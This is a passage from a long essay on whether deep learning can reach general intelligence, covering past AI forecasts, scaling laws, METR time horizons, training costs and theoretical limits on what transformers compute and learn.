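| Before 2030, there will be a deep-learning language model that Marcus admits is significantly better | 97% | Basically agreed |
| Before 2030, one will make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | Thought the wording too vague |
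| When most people agree that AGI exists, it will be an important descendant of the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Thought "descendant" too loose |
| The same, and without a paradigm shift towards symbolic systems of the kind Marcus favours | 66% | 80% that symbols will be needed |
| The same, and without any other paradigm shift | 40% | 90% that one will be needed |

Marcus compared his 80% probability for symbols with 34% for Alexander, which he got by subtracting 66 from 100. But 10 of those 34 points are for an AGI that does not descend from deep learning, so Alexander's probability for symbols could be as low as 24%. By Alexander's own numbers, a further paradigm shift was more likely than not, so the two men disagreed less about whether scaling would be enough than the tone of their exchange suggests.

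Marcus offered to bet on the last two predictions, but nobody can settle those bets until people agree that AGI exists. Even then, they might disagree about what counts as a paradigm shift. Marcus would count a system in which a language model is only one component, alongside a memory for symbolic statements. He also said he would make a video admitting he was wrong if a "GPT-10", larger than GPT-3 but otherwise the same, could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives. Later models do not fit that condition neatly, because developers have changed the training as well as the size.

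### Forecasts of success that failed

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of symbolic AI, made some of the best-known early forecasts. In 1957, he and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1965, he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

Simon had some grounds for this. The Logic Theorist, a program he had worked on with Newell, had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. It searched through possible steps and used rules of thumb to decide which to try. But the number of possibilities grows very quickly in harder problems. With 30 legal moves at each turn, a chess program faces 729 million sequences after three moves by each side. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world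 champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, three decades after the deadline. It had special chips that examined about 200 million positions a second, and it could not play any other game. By 1985, the deadline for Simon's broader forecast, no machine had come close to fulfilling it.

In 1970, Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it. Charles Rosen, who led the robot project that the article described, told Olazaran that the article contained a lot of rubbish but had brought his group "a lot of notoriety". Like Rosenblatt, the symbolic researchers had benefited from publicity and then objected to its results.

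Symbolic AI had its largest commercial success in the 1980s with expert systems. To build one, engineers interviewed specialists and wrote down what they knew as rules, such as "if a patient has these symptoms and this test result, consider that infection." MYCIN, a program from Stanford in the 1970s, used several hundred such rules to recommend antibiotics. In one evaluation, independent experts judged 65% of its recommendations acceptable, slightly more than for any of the medical specialists it was compared with, but doctors never used it in routine practice.

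XCON, an expert system that checked customers' computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation, saved the company millions of dollars a year. In 1982, Japan's government began a ten-year programme to build computers for this style of reasoning. However, expert systems were expensive to maintain, because new products and knowledge required new rules, which could interfere with existing ones. They also failed abruptly on cases their developers had not anticipated. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and the Japanese programme ended in 1992 without producing the intelligent machines its supporters had hoped for.

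One response was that the systems needed more rules. Douglas Lenat had started Cyc in 1984 to give computers common sense by writing down everyday knowledge, such as that people who die stay dead. In 1986, he estimated that this would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work. By 2017, Cyc had about 24.5 million rules, nearly a hundred times as many. It had found commercial uses but had not become generally intelligent.

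Hinton made the most famous failed forecast about deep learning. In 2016, he told an audience in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now", because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years, though he added that it might take ten. According to Nautilus, no radiologist had lost their job to deep learning by 2022. In 2025, American hospitals were short of radiologists, and training programmes offered a record number of places.

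The tools did improve, and by 2025 US regulators had cleared hundreds of AI products for radiology. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29% more cancers than those who did not, and had 44% fewer scans to read. But many products detect only one or a few conditions, and may do worse on images from another hospital's machines. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for the diagnosis. Faster reading can also lead hospitals to order more scans.

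Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had been thinking only of image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may prove right about the direction. Still, a student who avoided radiology on his advice in 2016 would have missed a decade of strong demand, and in 2026 radiologists still have a profession and use AI as a tool.

### What past verdicts can support

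Researchers' past successes rule out a permanent limit to deep learning where critics put one, but they are very weak evidence about whether there is one further on. This is because researchers would have overcome every earlier obstacle whether there is no limit or there is one short of general intelligence that nobody has reached yet. Alexander's comparison of the sizes of models and brains is a separate argument and has to be judged separately.

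Several critics of neural networks took a failure of existing networks to be permanent when it was due to a missing training method, too little data or too small a model, so someone who now concludes from the latest model's mistakes that it can never be fixed deserves some scepticism. But Simon, Lenat and Hinton made a similar mistake when each took success on part of a problem as a guide to how soon the rest would follow.

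The argument that an approach needs more time does not help much either, because both sides have used it. Block said that perceptrons needed more work, and he was right. Lenat's supporters said the same of Cyc, but so far they have not been proved right. Marvin Denicoff, who funded AI research at the Office of Naval Research for many years, told Olazaran that he had often heard researchers ask for "one more year" or "just one more million dollars". The requests that later proved justified would have sounded to him much like the others. Papert describes the same difficulty from the researcher's side. It would have been foolish to dismiss the Wright brothers because a short hop on a beach is not air travel, but a little intelligence is much harder to recognise than a short flight.

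It is also hard to know how often either side has been wrong, because people remember some predictions better than others. The prediction that neural networks were finished makes a good story because networks later succeeded. People who correctly said in 1985 that expert systems would disappoint are quoted much less, and so are those who made cautious forecasts that came true. Historians of AI therefore cannot calculate a failure rate by counting the famous mistakes.

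Even famous quotations can be unreliable. Minsky disowned one attributed to him. Nautilus quotes a 1957 New Yorker article as saying that the perceptron was capable of "what amounts to thought", while Olazaran dates the article to 1958 and quotes the phrase as "original thought". Predictions with dates and probabilities, like those of Marcus and Alexander, avoid much of this problem because both sides publish them before anyone knows who is right.

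The exclusive-or result has held up better than any of the forecasts. Minsky and Papert stated exactly which machines it covered, so later researchers could see that they had to change the machine. Their guess about networks with more layers, which they did not limit in this way, was overturned in less than twenty years.

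## Whether the returns to scaling have run out

Deep learning has stalled if new models are no better than old ones. Developers expected models to keep getting better largely because of scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's loss to the size of the network and the amount of data.

### The scaling law

The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 transformers, the largest with 16 billion parameters, and fitted this equation to the results:

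L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters, which are the network's adjustable numbers (nearly all of them weights).
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited network. A sets how large this term is, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the network grows.
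- B/D^β is the extra loss from having limited text, with B and β playing the same roles.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. More parameters and data can reduce the last two terms, which are the reducible part of the loss, but not E. The table shows the calculation for Chinchilla, which the team trained, and for a hypothetical model with ten times the parameters and training text.

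| | Chinchilla | Ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Operations (6ND) | 5.9 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| A/N^α | 0.0835 | 0.0382 |
| B/D^β | 0.1632 | 0.0856 |
| Reducible loss | 0.2467 | 0.1238 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.81 |

Using 100 times Chinchilla's computation halves the reducible loss and raises the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token from about 14% to 16%. Halving the reducible loss again would take another hundredfold increase, or 10,000 times Chinchilla's computation. The formula therefore predicts steeply diminishing returns, with each improvement costing developers more than the last.

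In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to use most of any extra computation to train larger networks. For ten times the computation, they recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same rate, or about 3.2 times each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about as much computation as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla clearly beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Developers had been making their networks too large for the amount of text they used, so for a while they could make progress just by dividing the same computation differently.

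The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a graph in the original paper and repeated the fit, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. The team had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for a typical data set. Besiroglu and colleagues think the original team would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify the narrow margins of error it reported.

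With the corrected constants, the same tenfold increases cut the reducible loss by slightly more than half, from 0.157 to 0.069. But Chinchilla is also closer to the minimum achievable loss than the published version suggests, so there is less left to gain. The corrected formula still supports the original practical advice. It recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, which is what Chinchilla used, while the published constants imply about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that discrepancies of up to 15.2% in the reported model sizes do not meaningfully change the results. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirms that parameters and data should grow together, though its margin of error is more than forty times wider than the original one.

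The 20-to-1 ratio only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often go far beyond it on purpose, because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run.

### Why loss does not predict abilities

A model can learn a new skill with almost no change in its loss, because the loss is an average over every token and most tokens have nothing to do with that skill. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard arithmetic problem, and that a new model raises the probability of those answers from 1% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.00045, which is too little to see on a loss curve.

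Tasks with many steps can also make gradual progress look sudden. If a proof has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete 12% of such proofs. At 95% per step it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. (This assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never notices and corrects them.)

OpenAI's figures show the same problem. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. These numbers are not comparable with Chinchilla's because OpenAI measures the loss on different text, taken from its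 own internal code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

He doesn't know the lowest possible loss either. He conjectures that as models approach it, smaller reductions in loss will bring larger gains in intelligence. Researchers at Google DeepMind say that a low loss does not prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. For example, a model could predict a popular misconception well because people write it often.

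### The slowdown in pretraining

Reports in late 2024 suggested that pretraining was yielding smaller improvements. OpenAI's next large model, then called Orion, reportedly improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and may have been no better at writing code. Sutskever told Reuters in November that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He had been one of the strongest believers in scaling, but his new company had much less money than its rivals, which gave him a commercial reason to favour other methods. The investor Marc Andreessen said that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities", as Marcus reports, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that scaling laws are not physical laws.

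A year later, in his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever divided the field's recent history into an "age of research" from 2012 to 2020 and an "age of scaling" from 2020 to 2025. He said the field was now returning to the age of research, "just with big computers". He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform everything. This is close to what the formula predicts, if halving the reducible loss no longer brings the abilities that people want.

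OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from its competitor Anthropic. GPT-5 followed that summer and used less computation for pretraining than GPT-4.5. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before.

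Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) suggests two temporary causes for the lack of much larger models. The first was a shortage of chips. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue the trend, and You estimates that this would have taken about three months on at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of 2025. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve its users and run experiments. Keeping up a hundredfold increase every two years would require ten times more computing capacity each year, which You calls unrealistic. The second cause was that researchers had found cheaper ways to get better results from the same chips.

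The loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 broadly support this account. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi points out that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3. OpenAI's pretraining progress therefore nearly stalled, but for much of that time OpenAI was not making its pretraining runs bigger, so the flat curve is poor evidence that a bigger run would have failed.

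The shape of the curve is open to question, partly because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during this period. If each new token covers more text, it is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is just as good. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the curve would understate the progress between 2023 and 2025. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Zvi doubts that this explains the whole pattern.

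### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

While progress in pretraining was stalled, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. It released the first, o1, in late 2024. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, had earlier worked on programs that play poker. He reportedly told a conference that year that letting such a program think for 20 seconds helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times longer.

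Longer reasoning also has diminishing returns. OpenAI's graph of o1's results shows accuracy rising with computation on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the computation. But large gains were available at the start because nobody had spent much on this kind of training before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several types of curve to four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, which it attributed to reasoning models.

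Marcus was right that people who thought pure scaling would be enough had to change their position, because the gains of 2025 came mainly from a new stage of training. But reasoning models are still transformers trained by gradient steps, and they depend on pretraining. Reinforcement learning works much better on a model that already succeeds some of the time, because a model that almost never finds a right answer gets almost no reward to learn from. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 was its first model to benefit much from writing out its reasoning, and that gave its researchers the idea of training for it. The new training is therefore better described as an extension of the current paradigm than as a replacement for it.

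The improvement in pretraining since GPT-5.3 doesn't show that pure scaling works again. OpenAI attributes the improvement mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, so some of it came from better methods. The company has not published enough detail for outsiders to tell how much came from better methods and how much from more computing.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), Marcus argues that much of the recent progress probably comes from connecting language models to symbolic tools, such as programs that run and check code. If he is right, some of the improvement in test scores is due to the combined system rather than the language model alone. The improvement would still count against the claim that progress in deep learning has stopped, unless "deep learning" means only the network without tools.

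### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test is a poor guide to long-term progress, because old models fail every question and later ones get almost all of them right. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, taking into account how difficult each one is. According to Epoch AI's pages on the index, GPT-4 scored about 126 in 2023, o1 scored 142 at the end of 2024, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 167, a gain of 17 points over GPT-5 in 13 months. That is slightly faster than the trend since September 2024, which Epoch puts at 14 points a year. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the index in November.

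The most detailed recent evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and published a report on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, using Anthropic's own version of the index, found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

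Anthropic had the right to censor the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. None of this makes it likely that the company's models have stopped improving.

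Researchers disagree about the cause of the acceleration. METR is confident that computation for training has not been growing faster, and attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it. Both could be partly right, because companies spend money on experiments and staff as well as on training.

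### METR's time horizons

METR is best known for measuring the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. It pays experienced programmers and other specialists to do software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. It then fits a curve showing how a system's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the system's 50% time horizon. A horizon of two hours means the system should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the system itself may finish them much faster.

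| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

These rounded figures come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR (2026) calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Its previous set of tasks had given 109 days, so the rate depends partly on which tasks METR chooses.

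METR was already running out of hard tasks when it measured Opus 4.6. The confidence interval for the model's 12-hour horizon ran from 5 hours to 66. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now includes the warning that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The measurements therefore cannot show whether the trend has continued since then.

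Some people use other measures to estimate the horizons of models that METR's tasks cannot measure. According to Naam, five points on the Epoch index correspond to about one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR has tested. At 14 points a year, the horizon would become about seven times longer each year. But this assumes that the relationship still holds for the models METR's tasks cannot measure.

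Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low standard, because the main problem with these systems is unreliability. Horizons are much shorter at 80%, but they are still growing. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Naam reports that Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours at 80%.

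The tasks are another weakness. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. In these tasks, a computer has to be able to mark every solution, there is nobody else to work with, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. METR accepts much of this and has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. These are good reasons not to read a 16-hour horizon as the ability to do two days of an employee's work, but they do not explain why the horizons kept getting longer on the same kind of task.

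### Performance inside AI companies

In September 2026, OpenAI published figures on how often its models succeeded at its own researchers' tasks. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, read the figures for January to July as showing no growth in what the models could do on their own. In November, OpenAI released a longer series using a revised method. Naam now finds growth from June to October, but much less than the trends in METR's chart and in AI 2027, a forecast of rapid progress, would imply.

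Naam estimates that OpenAI's models can complete tasks of about 16 minutes with an 80% success rate, and Google's can complete tasks of about 9 minutes at the same rate. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear instructions, impossible tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's results from the Epoch index gives task lengths 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

Part of this gap comes from how each organisation measures time. METR's contractors come to a task without knowing the project, and someone who works on it every day might be up to ten times faster. Even if the full factor of ten applied, OpenAI's models would still fall short of the extrapolation by a factor of about three. The researchers' tasks probably changed too, since people tend to give better systems harder work. This could hide some progress, although grouping the tasks by length should remove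 part of the effect.

The forecasts that Naam criticises now look much too optimistic about ordinary research work. His figures are also a good reason to distrust any estimate of AI's abilities based only on tidy, automatically marked tasks. But the figures come from only two companies and a few months, and the latest show improvement.

### Money and text

Further scaling also requires more money. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass a billion dollars by 2027. At that rate, the cost rises a hundredfold in a little over five years. Cheaper chips let each dollar buy more computation, but even very rich companies cannot increase their spending this fast for long.

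Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) that Mythos Preview may have depended on an unusually large increase in training computation that Anthropic cannot repeat. Companies can pay for such a jump once, then must wait for new data centres. Progress would then come in bursts, and a gap of a year or two between them could look like the end of scaling.

Reinforcement learning may run into the same difficulty. Suppose a company uses 100 units of computation on pretraining and 1 on reinforcement learning. Multiplying the second amount by ten raises the total by only 9%, from 101 to 110. A second tenfold increase raises the total to 200, and a third raises it to 1,100. The early increases require little extra computation, but later ones require as much as scaling up pretraining. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post from early in the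 year, predicted that time horizons would grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027. Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Epoch index showed no sign of a slowdown by September 2026, but most of the period these forecasts cover is still to come.

Text could run out too. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, and that developers will run out of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, this would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2.7 × 10^28 operations, 27 times as many as the run that OpenAI decided not to attempt for GPT-5. Developers who use far more than 20 tokens per parameter would exhaust the supply sooner.

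Scaling would help less if the amount of training text stopped growing. Under the scaling law's published constants, giving Chinchilla ten times as many parameters but no extra text would cut its reducible loss by only 18%, compared with 50% if the text also grew tenfold. Developers can partly avoid this limit by repeating text, generating new text with other models, or training models in ways that learn more from the same text. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also produces its own training data.

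Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, while investigating Anthropic, saw no evidence that data, computation or a lack of new methods would seriously hold the company back over the next 12 months. METR says it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it learned more. It also looked only one year ahead, and shortages of money and text might take longer to have an effect.

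### Stalled and capped

Pretraining at OpenAI nearly stalled between 2023 and 2025, but the current paradigm did not, and pretraining has since improved again. Every broad measure with figures from 2026 shows gains, including Naam's, which is the least favourable. Deep learning is therefore still producing progress as of late 2026, though progress on messy work is much slower than many forecasts assumed.

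These trends cannot show whether progress will level off below general intelligence, because growth towards a limit looks exponential at first. If time horizons followed an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 10,000 hours, they would be at almost exactly 16 hours when a pure exponential reached 16. With a ceiling of 100 hours, they would be at 13.8. METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 is far too wide to distinguish these cases, and METR declines to fit such curves because tiny differences in the data would lead to very different ceilings.

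## Mathematical arguments about what networks can compute and learn

If mathematicians proved that networks can never acquire some ability that general intelligence requires, deep learning alone could not produce general intelligence, however well the latest models performed or how fast they were improving. Mathematicians could prove this by showing that no setting of the weights produces the ability, that a network has too few steps for the calculation, or that training cannot find the right weights in a reasonable time.

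### What a network can represent

No choice of weights lets a single unit compute exclusive-or, but limits of this kind mostly disappear once a network has a hidden layer. In 1989, George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and his colleagues proved versions of the universal approximation theorem. According to the theorem, for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded range of inputs and any margin of error ε > 0, there is a network g with one hidden layer such that |g(x) − f(x)| < ε for every input x in the range. Later proofs extend the result to almost every nonlinear function that people might use in the units.

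It is easy to see why this works when there is only one input. Three units of the common kind that turns negative sums into zero can together make a tent:

max(0, x) − 2 × max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2)

This function is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2 and stays there, so its graph has the shape of a tent. Other weights make the tent taller, narrower or further along. Adding tents of height 1, 4 and 9 at x = 1, 2 and 3 gives connected straight lines that approximate x² between 0 and 3, with a largest error of 0.25. Using tents half as wide reduces the error to 0.0625, and narrower ones can bring it below any positive margin.

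The theorem puts no limit on the size of the network. Ten tents along one input become 100 combinations for two inputs and 10^784 for a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real networks need far fewer combinations because pictures and text have regular structure, but the theorem does not guarantee this. The theorem also applies only within the chosen range of inputs. The last tent for x² ends at x = 4, so for an input of 100 the network outputs 0 instead of 10,000.

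Data and training are missing too. The forum post *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* points out that a lookup table of every text seen so far and what came next would also reach any achievable accuracy eventually. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 sequences of 20 tokens, and the world's usable public text is only about 3 × 10^14 tokens long. The post also gives copying a binary number as an example of a function that a network can represent but may not learn. If the training examples are all odd, they all end in 1, so always writing 1 in the last place fits them as well as copying does, and the network may get even numbers wrong.

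Universal approximation still helps answer the criticism that language models are "stochastic parrots". Critics who use this phrase often compare language models with n-gram models, which predict the next word by counting what followed the previous few words in the training text. Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that an n-gram model with a fixed window cannot add two whole numbers of any length. Language models would certainly be limited if they were only n-gram models, but large networks can represent far more. Guerzhoy also classes LeCun's complaint that language models lack world models as a claim about learning, because a large enough network could represent a world model if training could find it.

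### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. If it has 100, a ten-word question and a 10,000-word document both go through 100 layers before the model produces the next token. A longer input means more calculations in parallel but not more in sequence.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) describe the resulting limit, which they had proved earlier. A transformer that answers as soon as it has read its input can solve only problems in a class called TC0. These are the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. The number of components may grow, but no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, and each component can do little more than check whether enough of its inputs are on. TC0 includes adding and multiplying long numbers. It is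 an upper limit, so a particular transformer may be able to do less.

Tracking a ball under one of five cups is probably outside this class. The task is to work out where the ball ends up, given its starting position and a list of swaps. If it starts under cup 3 and the swaps are 1–3, 3–5, 1–4 and 2–4, it moves to cup 1, stays there, moves to cup 4 and ends under cup 2. Computer scientists believe that no TC0 circuit can do this for lists of every length, but nobody has proved it. If similar conjectures hold, one pass is also not enough to tell whether a map of one-way streets has a route from one point to another.

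The limit applies when inputs can be any length, and a deep network may still handle quite long ones. Two swaps in a row can be combined into a single rearrangement of the cups. Repeating this pairing reduces 1,024 swaps to one rearrangement in ten rounds, and a million swaps in 20. The result therefore rules out a single network that is right for every list, but it does not give a length at which a 100-layer network must fail. The difficulty was not purely theoretical, as Merrill and Sabharwal cite experiments from 2023 in which GPT-4 did worse on problems that needed longer chains of dependent steps.

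### How reasoning steps lift the limit

The ball problem becomes easy if the model can write down the ball's position after each swap. It can compute each new position in one pass, because that position depends only on the last one and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from different numbers of intermediate steps. The table gives rough numbers for an input of 1,000 tokens.

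| Growth in the number of steps | Steps for 1,000 tokens | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | At most the problems in TC0 |
| Logarithmic | About 10 | Perhaps slightly more, but not the one-way street problem |
| Linear | About 1,000 | Track the ball, or imitate any other machine with a fixed number of states |
| Quadratic | About 1 million | Solve the one-way street problem |
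| Any fixed power | About 1 billion for a cube | Solve every yes-or-no problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and no others |

A problem can be solved in "polynomial time" if the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Computer scientists use this as a rough test of whether a computer can solve the problem in practice.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved the positive results by showing that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape one square at a time. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine, including which way the machine moved. To work out the next step, the transformer adds up the moves to find the current square, then looks back through its earlier tokens for the symbol the machine last wrote there.

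The network averages over earlier tokens instead of adding them up, so square 3 appears as 0.3 after ten steps and 0.25 after twelve. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this problem by rescaling each average together with 1 divided by the number of steps. Both 0.3 ÷ (1/10) and 0.25 ÷ (1/12) equal 3, so the network can recognise that the two averages represent the same square.

Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a stricter limit on the precision of the numbers inside the network, according to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026). They found that intermediate steps let a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve problems that would otherwise need more and more layers.

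But these proofs show only that suitable weights exist. They assume an idealised form of attention (the operation that draws on earlier tokens) and slight changes to the standard design, and one wrong step could make the later ones wrong. Running a large model a billion times to answer one question would also be impractical. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) also covers what training finds, though any proof of this kind applies only to the tasks and training methods it assumes.

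If the conjectures hold, the one-pass limit therefore restricts what transformers can compute when they must answer at once. It does not apply to the current paradigm, which gives models time to reason. People have a similar limit. Few could name the right cup immediately after reading a list of 1,000 swaps, but most could work it out with a pencil.

### The argument that learning is intractable

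The most ambitious attempt to prove a cap is about learning. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that nobody can build human-like AI by machine learning in practice, whatever method they use. Their argument has five steps:

1. Human thought is a form of computation, so some algorithm produces human behaviour. (They grant this for the sake of argument.)
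2. To build human-like AI by machine learning, an engineer has to find an algorithm that at least roughly matches human behaviour, using samples of that behaviour. They call this problem AI-by-Learning.
3. A different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, is intractable, which means that the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.
4. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.
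5. So there is no fast method for AI-by-Learning, and engineers cannot build human-like AI this way.

Intractable problems quickly become impractical to solve as they grow. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30.

Van Rooij and colleagues make the engineer's task look as easy as possible. The engineer has perfect data and may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The algorithm A has to fit in a limited amount of memory and satisfy this condition:

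Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

- s is a situation, written as a string of n ones and zeros.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those a person might show in situation s.
- |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a random behaviour would be suitable.
- ε(n) is the required improvement over chance. It can be very small, as long as it does not shrink faster than one divided by some fixed power of n.

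Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten are suitable, so random choice succeeds 1% of the time. If n is 100 and the required improvement over chance is 1/n², an algorithm that succeeds 1.01% of the time is good enough. The learning method needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such an algorithm.

The Perfect-vs-Chance problem gives a set of examples, each pairing a string of bits with a single bit, and asks which of two cases holds. Either some small, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and one of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but this is unproven.

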